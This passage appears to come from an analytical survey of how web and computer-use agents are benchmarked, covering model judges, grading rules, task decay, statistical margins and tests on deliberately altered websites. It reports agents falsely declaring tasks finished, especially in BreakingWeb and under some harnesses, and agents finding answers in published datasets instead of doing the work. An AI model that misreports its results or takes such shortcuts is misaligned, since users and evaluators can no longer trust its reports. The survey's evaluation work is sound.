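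The lead changed hands quickly. In May, Salakhutdinov (2026), one of the benchmark's makers, congratulated Microsoft's Webwright team on taking first place. In September, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reported 66.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. GPT-5.5's 88.0% in October is the highest of these published results.

### How much of the difficulty was the step limit?

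Jang and colleagues later reran Opus 4.6 with a limit of 200 steps instead of 100. They report on the benchmark's website that its full-completion rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5% (153 of 200 tasks). Even if Opus completed all 91 easy and medium tasks in the second run, it must have completed at least 62 of the 109 hard ones (57%), compared with 11% in the first run. Most of its failures on hard tasks in the first run were therefore due to the step limit.

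More steps don't help every agent. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, the small model Qwen-3.5-VL-9B completed one task within 100 steps and no more by step 200, while Opus's completion rate rose from about 10% to 65%. Qwen mostly switched back and forth between tabs without making progress. The hard tier does separate these two agents, but the 100-step limit hid most of the difference.

The longer limit makes runs slower and more expensive. A 100-step run with Opus takes about half an hour and costs about $2.50, and few people would wait an hour for a shopping comparison. A 100-step limit is a defensible way to measure what users would put up with, but a poor way to determine which tasks an agent can do at all.

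Some failures remained after 200 steps. Most often, Opus collected the information but never produced the spreadsheet or summary the user had asked for. Sometimes it stopped using the browser halfway and tried to write a script, which failed. On tasks with many similar parts, such as the stadiums, it tended to stall after finishing some of them.

The last of these problems may explain why CUAWright helped GPT-5.4 so much. An agent in a terminal can write a program that repeats the same search for 30 places, and it can save each result in a file instead of keeping it in its context. When Lu and colleagues took the file system away from GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a desktop benchmark, the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. They didn't repeat this test on Odysseys, so the explanation is only plausible there.

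### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks that combine websites, office programs and files, such as claiming expenses or filling in a visa form. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. *OSWorld2.0* reports that the best agent scored 20.6% when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. By early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. These figures suggest that the top score on a very hard test nearly quadrupled in under three months.

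The 20.6% and 77.9% scores measure different things, however. The first is the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 completed in full, while the second gives partial credit for reaching some of the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task. Opus 4.8's partial-credit score at launch was already 54.8%. For full completion, Steel.dev lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the best result with the benchmark's original tasks and grading. It also lists 41.7% for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. So agents improved quickly, but they still failed to finish most tasks.

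The choice of score can also change the ranking:

| Agent | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |

The three agents rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Only a few tasks separate them on full completion, so their order on that measure means little. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit because those scores are more spread out, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion. Full completion is more informative for someone who wants to hand over an expense claim, because a claim with one wrong figure may be sent back.

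GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of these tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. On nearly the same set of tasks, CUAWright raised GPT-5.5's full-completion rate from 13.9% to 25.7%. It barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's rate (27.3% to 27.6%), but cut the cost per task from $13.90 to $4.40. The Odysseys finding that a better harness can leave few or no unsolved tasks in a hard tier may therefore not extend to this kind of work.

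### What "hard" means near the top of the scale

Once the best agents pass nearly every task, a tier has too few failures left to compare them. In the hard tier of Online-Mind2Web, one task is worth 1.4 points. Suppose that one agent would complete 95% of all such tasks and another 97%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of tasks each agent would have to attempt is roughly

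*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

Testers need fewer tasks to distinguish the two agents if they give both the same ones. But they would still need nearly 400, even in the most favourable case, where the better agent fails only tasks that the other also fails. The difference matters in practice because the weaker agent fails 5% of tasks and the better one only 3%.

Nine failures in 300 tasks are also few enough to examine one by one. Some may come from outdated tasks and others from a single awkward control. Artificial Analysis traced its leaders' losses to two line-following tasks and learned more from that than it could have from any tier's average.

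For the best agents, "hard" on Online-Mind2Web still means that the task is long for a person. The label can help predict how long a run will take or how much it will cost, particularly for agents that operate a page by clicking, but it no longer helps much in predicting whether the agent will fail. For a small model that completes a third of the benchmark, the label may still work as Xue and colleagues intended. A developer who changes an agent's harness can also rerun the hard tasks to check that nothing has broken.

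## How far can a reported score be trusted?

The makers of Browser Use reported a success rate of 89% on WebVoyager. When Xue and colleagues tested the agent on Online-Mind2Web in early 2025, it completed 30.0% of the tasks. The table shows Xue and colleagues' human-graded results alongside the published WebVoyager scores collected in *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026).

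| Agent | WebVoyager, as published | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Online-Mind2Web has harder tasks, which could explain much of the fall even if both scores are accurate. But the order of the agents also changed. Browser Use was two points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager and 31 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web, so at least one of the two comparisons is a poor guide to which agent is better. The tasks, grading, test rules, harness and chance can all move a score enough to change the order.

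### Shortcuts

Xue and colleagues built a naive search agent that solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The Online-Mind2Web sample had about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. With that benchmark's actual mix of tiers, the agent's score would be about 23%.

Success on a task that a search engine can solve is weak evidence that an agent can operate a website, even though a user might well want that task done. If Operator solved all of the 51% of WebVoyager tasks that the naive agent could solve, its overall score of 87% would imply a success rate of (87 − 51) ÷ 49, or about 73%, on the tasks that required more than a search.

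Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager tasks ask for well-known facts or for things that a simple query finds. A language model may be able to answer some of these without searching, because it has probably learned facts such as the men's 100 metres world record in training.

Agents can also find a benchmark's answers online. *AssistantBench* is public, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found eight cases in which an agent came across the right answer in the published dataset or in a research paper. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of searching. Eight cases is a small number in an analysis of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, but a language model did the first pass through the logs and may have missed some.

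Ohio State University's NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, asks all testers to follow the rule against starting from Google, but readers can check whether they did only if the testers publish their runs.

### Tasks that go out of date

About two years after Mind2Web appeared, nearly half of the tasks that Xue and colleagues revisited had gone out of date. The dataset page for their own benchmark lists 46 tasks that they replaced between 3 November 2025 and 2 January 2026. They replaced 36 of these at once because the tasks no longer worked or the sites had started using CAPTCHAs. Three of the 36 had already needed an update in April.

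Agents tested before those changes were therefore scored on a partly different set of tasks from agents tested after them. When the maintainers replace a task, they try to keep the same website and a similar reference length, so average difficulty probably changed little. But 46 tasks account for 15 points of the total score, and the best agents in 2026 differ by only one or two tasks.

Keeping tasks that can no longer be completed lowers every agent's score, but removing them requires testers to decide which tasks those are, and testers have an interest in the answer. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues consider many of them only difficult. If Browser Use had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been 81% instead of 89%. The developers of Skyvern, another web agent, edited tasks instead. For example, they changed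 a task that asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to require only 4.5 stars, so the agent no longer has to page through the results.

More than 75 WebVoyager tasks also contain fixed dates that have since passed. Agent-E's developers moved these dates forward eight months, and many others don't say how they handled them. The choice affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date. Akkil and colleagues avoid the problem by writing relative dates, such as "20 days from now", and filling in the actual date when the test runs.

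### How a model judge grades a run

WebJudge, the model judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, works in three stages. It first lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy, which for the Uniqlo task would be the men's blazers category, the colour black and the size M. It then describes every screenshot, rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated at or above a threshold. Finally, it uses the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to return "success" or "failure".

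The middle stage is meant for long runs. A judge may lose track of what the agent did if it reads every screenshot, but if it reads only the last one, it can't tell whether the agent set a filter twenty steps earlier.

WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because agents often claim things that never happened, and they found that WebVoyager's judge, which does use the answer, passed many failed runs for this reason. But without the answer, on tasks that ask for information, WebJudge cannot detect when an agent opens the right page but fails to tell the user what was on it.

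With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from theirs by an average of only 3.8 points. The second figure is better than the first because the two kinds of error partly cancel, as Operator's results show. People passed 184 of its 300 runs, WebJudge passed 175, and the two agreed on 251. If *F* is the number of failed runs that WebJudge passed and *M* the number of successful runs that it failed, then

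*F* + *M* = 300 − 251 = 49 and *F* − *M* = 175 − 184 = −9,

so *F* is about 20 and *M* about 29. One verdict in six was wrong, yet the score was off by three points. For Claude 3.7 the same calculation gives 13 and 40. Those errors cancelled less, and WebJudge's score for it was nine points too low.

The choice of underlying model matters as well. With GPT-4o in place of o4-mini, WebJudge gave the same Operator runs 71.8% instead of 58.3%.

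How far the errors cancel depends on how good the agent is. Let *s* be the true success rate, *m* the share of successes that the judge misses, and *f* the share of failures that it passes. The judge will report

*r* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

On Operator's runs, *m* was about 16% and *f* about 17%. A judge with these error rates would report 24% for an agent that completes 10% of its tasks, and 82% for one that completes 97%. It would overstate the scores of weak agents and understate those of strong ones, making the two look closer than they are. The rates vary from agent to agent, so the formula is unsuitable for correcting published scores, but it suggests that a judge that was adequate in early 2025 may be too inaccurate for agents that rarely fail.

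Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) gives both kinds of score for five agents:

| Agent | Graded by people | Graded by WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | −3.0 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 |

Navigator leads in both columns, but its two scores differ by 14 points, or 42 tasks. Claude 4.5 moves from last place to second. That jump is weaker evidence of disagreement between the graders than it seems, because the human scores for the two Claude models came from Google and the WebJudge scores came from Yutori's own tests, so the graders may have scored different runs.

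Careerflow says WebJudge's error is 6 to 10%. Careerflow has a commercial interest in that claim because it charges $3,500 to grade a full set of runs for the official leaderboard, but the error appears even larger for some agents in Yutori's figures. The leaderboard now requires both a WebJudge score and a human score.

Many of the highest scores come from custom or undisclosed grading methods. Steel.dev notes that Browser Use graded its 97.0% with its own model judge. According to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), OpenAI has not disclosed how it graded GPT-5.4, and Browserbase used another custom judge for Claude Opus 4.8. A table that ranks these results together therefore partly reflects differences between the judges. Copying results can also introduce errors. Steel.dev lists an Enhans agent called ACT-1 at 81.9%, 54.5% and 35.1% in the three tiers, and Careerflow lists the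 same numbers for ACT-2, a later name, so one of the two labels is almost certainly wrong.

### Are newer judges better?

Using a newer model in the same procedure has not clearly helped. *StructAgent* (2026) used a recent Qwen model in a judge modelled on WebJudge, and the judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86%). WebJudge's three stages may not be essential either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers 931 runs on phones, WebJudge was 87.6% accurate, while a simple judge with the same underlying model was 90.8% accurate and used a twentieth of the tokens.

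Judges seem to grade more accurately when they have more informative evidence. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the requests a page sends while the agent works, which can show whether a filter took effect. It agreed with human graders on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. But these agents are weak, with success rates near 30%, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with human graders about 70% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would grade a strong agent.

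Another option is to let the judge decline to answer. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application before it decides. It gave a verdict on 82% of runs on phone tasks and was right on 95.1% of those. On desktop tasks in OSWorld, it gave a verdict on 78% and was right on 88.7% of those. People could grade the remaining runs, which would cost much less than having them grade every run.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built a stricter judge, the Universal Verifier, at Microsoft and describe it in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). It writes its criteria before it is given the run, so the agent's actions can't influence them. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and separately checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the basket.

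Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with WebJudge on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge agreed with human graders on 64% of the runs and passed 40% of those the graders failed. The Universal Verifier agreed with them on 88% and passed 8% of those the graders failed. When Rosset and colleagues regraded a GPT-5 agent with the Universal Verifier, the agent's score fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web.

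The lower figures may be too low. On the Fara-7B runs, the Universal Verifier also failed 31% of the runs that people passed. If its error rates were the same for GPT-5, the formula above would give a true rate of about 67% for a reported 48.6%, which is higher than the original score. For WebVoyager, it would give an impossible 103%, so the error rates must differ between the agents. The regrading is good evidence that the older judges pass many runs that a careful reviewer would question, but it doesn't show how many tasks GPT-5 completed.

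### Programmed checks and human graders

A programmed check is consistent, but it accepts only the outcomes its writer foresaw. If the stored answer is "45 minutes", a crude check will reject "three quarters of an hour".

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) measured how much this matters. Its makers had experts grade 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena++, and compared their verdicts with those of 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own checks. No model judge was best on every benchmark, and the programmed checks tended to report success rates that were too low. On WebArena, the results were:

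| Model | Graded by experts | Programmed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Even if every run that passed the checks was a real success, the checks rejected at least 44% of Claude 3.7's successful runs. The experts scored Claude 22 points above Qwen, but the gap was only about one point under the checks, which also wrongly ranked Qwen above GPT-4o.

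Programmed checks can be much more accurate when they inspect what the agent changed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), checks that read the final state of desktop programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched on 95. A check on a saved file or a database entry doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its answer. Testers can rarely write such checks for live websites, because they have no access to the sites' databases.

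The human verdicts are not perfect either. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench* counts as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the advert whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress advert with a phone screenshot. If the same share of Claude's successes on WebArena were wrong, its success rate would drop from 55% to about 40%, still well above the 30.8% from the programmed checks.

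In the same study, two people graded each of the 106 Fara-7B runs and disagreed on 22 of them. After they saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to the verifier in some cases, but in others they seem to have corrected oversights. One grader had been inclined to pass a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, but the grader had missed a cheaper car in the results.

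Written criteria make human grading more consistent. Akkil and colleagues attached explicit rules for success and failure to every task, and their graders agreed 95.9% of the time. Small differences in strictness still matter when scores are high. Yutori's internal evaluation scored Navigator n1.5 at 94.5%, and outside graders later scored it at 97.3%, which cuts the agent's failure rate by about half, from 5.5% to 2.7%.

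### The rules of the test

Two people at or working with Emergence AI, Akkil and colleagues' company, reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks. From this and a review of earlier tests, the team identified 11 shortcomings. Some concern wording. For example, one task tells the agent to "book" a hotel when its designers only wanted the agent to find one, so a careful agent might stop to ask for payment details. Others concern conditions that testers choose. Of the 11 published results the team compared, only three include the country in which the agent ran, and only three include a rule for CAPTCHAs. The country matters because a site may show different content, or an extra cookie banner, in another country.

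Browser Use's developers had a model judge grade the runs and then had people review only those it had marked as failed or unclear. This procedure can only raise a score. For example, if people had reviewed only the Operator runs that WebJudge failed on Online-Mind2Web, they would have restored about 29 successes and left the 20 false passes in place, and Operator would have scored 68% instead of 61%.

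To fix these problems, Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised benchmark with 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use. A person may solve CAPTCHAs, and testers may repeat a run after an outside fault such as a site outage, but not after the agent's own mistake. Operator scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager.

The tasks changed too, so the 18-point difference does not measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. As a rough estimate, if Operator had solved all of the easiest 15% of the old tasks, removing them would lower its score from 87% to about 85%. Roughly a tenth of the new tasks require deeper reasoning or longer navigation, and failing all of them would lower the score only to about 76%. At least seven points would then come from something else, such as the fixed website, stricter grading, a different mix of sites, or the tasks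 that OpenAI left out without identifying them. The mix of sites could matter a good deal, because Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com.

How blocked runs are graded can also change the score. Rosset and colleagues grade each run twice, once for whether the agent acted sensibly and once for whether the user got the result. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 64.9% on the first measure and 48.6% on the second. By their definitions, the gap should come mainly from runs in which a login wall, a CAPTCHA or an unavailable product stopped an agent that had done its part. A developer looking for faults in the agent would want the first figure, and someone deciding whether to use it would want the second.

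### The same model in two harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the Princeton project in which o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed places between harnesses, also recorded what each run cost. Its pages on *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* give the success rate and the cost of running all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks:

| Model | SeeAct | Cost | Browser-Use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
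| o3 | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | $271 | 36.3% | $237 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | $292 | 38.3% | $926 |

The five models average about 35% in both SeeAct and Browser-Use, so neither harness is better overall. GPT-5 ranks first in SeeAct but fourth in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 ranks last in SeeAct but second in Browser-Use. The researchers conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception.

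The costs are less reliable than the scores. According to Princeton's main results page in October 2026, a counting error had exactly doubled the costs of some models but not others, and the team had not yet recalculated them. Even if GPT-5's $736 cost with Browser-Use were halved, Browser-Use would still be more than twice as expensive as SeeAct for that model. DeepSeek V3's Browser-Use run is listed at $215 on the main page but $37 on the harness's own page, a difference that double counting can't explain.

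Claude 3.7 did far better in Xue and colleagues' tests, where it used Anthropic's computer-use tools and completed 56.3% of tasks. The grading and step limits may also differ, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. But a reader looking up "Claude 3.7 on Online-Mind2Web" could find 28%, 38% or 56%.

A harness can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to browsing. *AssistantBench* instructs agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness instructed them to write an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness's instruction, and the benchmark graded their explanations for giving up as wrong answers.

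### Chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its designers could have chosen. If an agent completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Claude 3.7's score of 56.3% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.563 × 0.437 ÷ 300), or about 6 points either way. For its 32.4% on the 74 hard tasks, the margin is about 11 points, so its success rate on hard tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 22% to 43%. Scores for single websites are even less precise. Operator's 35% on Booking.com comes from 35 tasks and has a margin of about 16 points.

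These margins are probably too small because Online-Mind2Web's tasks are not fully independent. Its 300 tasks come from 136 websites, and an agent that can't operate a site's date picker will tend to fail every task there that needs it. The tasks therefore carry less information than 300 unrelated ones would.

Repeating the test on the same tasks shows only how much the agent's score varies from run to run. Princeton's table has only one run per entry, so it can't show this variation. Xue and colleagues repeated the grading three times with GPT-4o. The success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is small compared with the differences between judges.

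The margins of error on two agents' scores also don't directly show whether one agent is better, because both attempted the same tasks. Operator completed 15 more tasks than Claude 3.7. If the two samples were independent, the margin of error on their five-point difference would be about eight points, so the lead could be chance. Because the tasks were shared, the test instead depends on *D*, the number of tasks that exactly one of the two agents completed. A lead of 15 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if 15 ÷ √*D* exceeds 1.96, so *D* must be 58 or lower. The OSU NLP Group publishes human verdicts for each task, so anyone can count these tasks for the agents it covers, but people outside the company can't do so for an agent with only a total score.

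More tasks would shrink these margins of error but would not correct a biased judge. Navigator's margin on 300 tasks is about five points, while the gap between its human and WebJudge scores is 14 points. With 3,000 tasks, the margin would fall below two points, but the gap would probably remain.

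## Do agents keep their scores when pages load badly or look different?

Agents mostly do not keep their scores. In a September 2026 test, researchers deliberately changed websites but kept the tasks the same, and the success rates of six agents fell by 18 to 28 percentage points. The agents' ranking did not change.

### Why testers change one thing at a time

When an agent fails on a live website, testers often can't tell why. *WebFovea* (2026) breaks down the results for 100 public tasks on live sites. The agent answered about 55 correctly, counting the best result from all its runs. In 13 tasks the stored answer was out of date or used a different definition, and in another 16 the site was unreachable from the testers' network. More than half of the failures may therefore have had nothing to do with the agent.

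A controlled test runs each task twice on a website that the testers host. The instruction and the rule for success are the same both times, but the testers alter a feature of the site for one of the runs. The effect of the change is

drop = success rate on the unchanged site − success rate on the changed site

Tasks that are too hard for the agent don't add to the drop in score, because the agent fails them in both runs. Tasks with wrong answer keys don't add to it either. An agent can fail just one run through bad luck, but this can happen in either run, so it mostly averages out over many tasks.

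Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, describe an agent trying to return a purchase on an imitation of Amazon. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the return on the unchanged site. On the changed site, the server sent back a confirmation but never recorded the return, and the agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order. The false confirmation is the obvious explanation for the failure, because nothing else differed.

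Live tests are still useful for finding problems to test separately. *BrowserArena* collected open-web tasks from users and had people comment on the agents' individual steps. Agents repeatedly had trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. The researchers then built a separate set of tasks for each problem and found that models differed in how they handled them.

### What copies of websites make possible

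REAL, the sandbox by Garg and colleagues, includes a copy of Uber. A tester can add settings to its web address to make the search for a driver fail, slow the search down or change how the site calculates prices. Another setting hides the labels that describe page elements to screen readers. Many agents also rely on these labels. REAL's sites keep their data in the browser, so a program can compare the data before and after a run to identify exactly what the agent changed.

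People completed 96.4% of REAL's 112 tasks with a three-minute limit per task, while the best agent in the 2025 results completed about 43%. Agents often failed to check the page even when it worked properly. For example, an agent buying two items might click the wrong button for the second and then check out with only the first.

REAL leaves out logins, CAPTCHAs, and the natural frequency of errors. It can show what an agent does when no driver is available, but not how often that happens to Uber users.

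### Adding faults to existing benchmarks

Building copies takes a lot of work, so Kara, Faisal and Nath looked for a way to add faults to existing benchmarks. Their first version, *WABER*, tested two agents on WebArena and measured reliability, speed and cost. They developed the idea further in *WAREX* (2025).

Both tools use a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts each request, fetches the page and either passes it on or replaces it with a faulty version. A tester can choose the type of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to a certain page or at random. The agent and the benchmark need no changes, and the agents' success rates did not fall when they ran through the proxy without faults.

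Kara and colleagues ran GPT-4o on three benchmarks, using a different agent for each. In the network fault, the page loaded for ten seconds and then showed an error, and in the server fault, the website returned a standard error page. They also repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
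| Network fault | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network fault, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server fault | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server fault, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, the instruction reversed nearly all of the drop in success. GPT-4o could evidently recover from these faults but didn't refresh the page without being told to. The instruction helped less on WebArena, where runs shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network fault because the agent usually declared the task impossible and stopped. The small decline on REAL after the instruction amounts to one task.

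The WebVoyager agent also goes to Google when a site fails, which probably explains why the server fault did less damage there. Each benchmark had its own agent, so we can't tell from the table whether the websites or the harnesses made recovery easier. WebVoyager's gain from the instruction after server faults is also uncertain, because Kara and colleagues put it at 0.25% in their text, while their table shows a rise from 30% to 41%.

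A third fault delayed the scripts that make buttons and other controls work. This hurt agents on WebArena and REAL but had almost no effect on WebVoyager, where live pages load many scripts and the proxy delayed only five per task. Kara and colleagues also tried a deceptive pop-up on REAL, and each of the three models they tested clicked it in at least 87% of tasks.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from faults. Its recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%, which could mean a rise from 18% to 34% or from 45% to 85%. Training on recovery seems to help, but refreshing is not always the right response. In one *RealGUINoise* (2026) condition, a "retry" button always leads back to the same error, so an agent that had only learned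 to retry would get stuck.

### Changing how a page looks and responds

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web pages they had altered. They built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and ran eight models on 149 tasks under seven conditions. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, so partly completed tasks get some credit.

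| Change to the website | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Actions that fail at random | 46% |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

The double-click rule lowered scores by far the most, even when the page explained it. In more than 96% of runs under this rule, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Few real websites other than file managers require a double click, so the largest drop came from one of the least realistic changes. The other four changes lowered the average score by about eight points.

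A group of computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They needed an average of 7.0 steps on the unchanged sites and 10.3 when each action had a 35% chance of failing. They seem to have done little more than repeat failed actions, since repeating each action until it works takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 1.54, attempts, which predicts 10.8 steps.

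*WebPageBench* makes a more realistic kind of change by keeping the task the same and using a different version of one control. In a train booking, for example, the agent picks the date from a popup calendar in one version and types it into the browser's standard date field in the other, where it must convert "4 October 2026" into the right numeric format. Both versions have the same request and conditions for success, so any difference in success must come from the control and the actions it requires. *ComponentBench* found large differences between controls, but it also used different tasks for different controls.

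Of the 152 tasks in *WebPageBench*, 87 are variants of this kind, made from 25 of the 65 original tasks. Most change one control, and some only switch to a dark colour theme. The published leaderboard combines the originals and variants into one score, so it doesn't show whether agents do better with the popup calendar or the date field.

### Recent agents on altered sites

Yin and colleagues tested more recent models on BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on seven imitation websites. Every task has an unchanged version and an altered one. The alterations include slow responses, misleading labels, near-identical products and messages that falsely confirm an action. Six models ran in the Browser-Use harness, and people attempted 140 of the tasks.

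| Agent | Unchanged site | Changed site | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was only four points behind people on the unchanged sites but 22 points behind on the changed ones. The two sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical, but a test on only unchanged sites would clearly have missed most of the gap. Yin and colleagues emphasise a smaller drop in people's scores, 5.7 points, which is based on people's second attempts at each task. The agents had only one attempt, so people's first attempts are a fairer comparison.

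Chance explains little of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 156 tasks on the changed sites that it had completed on the unchanged ones, while the reverse happened on only about 13 tasks. The 40-action limit doesn't explain the drop either, since fewer than 1% of runs reached it.

Agents lost the most, about 33 points on average, when they had to check whether an action had worked or abandon a blocked route. They lost only about seven points when they had to find another way to do something, but their scores on those tasks were already low. False confirmations were especially damaging. They affected about a sixth of the runs on changed sites, and agents failed 70% of those runs.

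Some of the altered tasks may be unfair. In one, the agent must choose the cheapest item in the electronics section, a cable at $7.99. The altered site adds three more cables at the same price, but the check accepts only the original, so an agent that chose one of the others would fail despite doing what the user asked. The site also ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the basket. About 40% of the altered tasks combine changes to different parts of the system in this way.

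Such lookalikes probably have little effect on the overall result. In a subset of the tasks, success fell by 4.8 points where the site only added lookalikes, by 51.5 where it only failed silently, and by 57.1 where it did both. The comparison is rough because these groups contain different tasks, but it suggests that silent failures lower success far more than lookalikes do.

The test doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both had near-perfect scores on the browser-based office tasks, but those scores don't show that they would check whether a website had saved their work.

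### Successes that agents only claim

In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified in BreakingWeb, the agent declared the run finished even though a required change was missing. Four of the six agents declared nearly every run finished, so their reports were almost useless for judging whether they had succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7's claims to have finished were more informative. It declared about 65% of its runs on changed sites finished, though only 45% of those had succeeded. Those successes amount to about 29% of all its runs on these sites, which is nearly all of its 31.6% total success rate. A user could therefore have assumed that any run Opus didn't declare finished had failed.

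The harness strongly affects how often an agent makes false claims. In *WebPageBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task finished when run in the OpenManus harness but completed only 59%. In OpenHands, the same model declared 63.8% finished and completed 62.5%. Buyers who rely on agents' own reports would choose the wrong harness for some models, because those reports can favor it by a wide margin.

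Agents can also complete a task without reporting it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands, 18 of the 87 successful runs ended without a completion signal. As a result, a user may think an order has failed and place it again.

Changes to a site can make false claims of success more common. Bai, Wang and colleagues found that agents overstated their success even on unchanged sites, as agents did in the office tasks. Under the double-click rules, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

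### Do all agents lose equally?

Some agents lose more than others, but the differences are usually too small to change their order. In BreakingWeb, all 15 pairs of agents kept the same order on the changed sites. In StressWeb, 25 of the 28 pairs kept their order when each model's scores were averaged across the six changed conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from fifth to third, Claude Haiku 4.5 overtook GLM-4.6V, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in the top two places.

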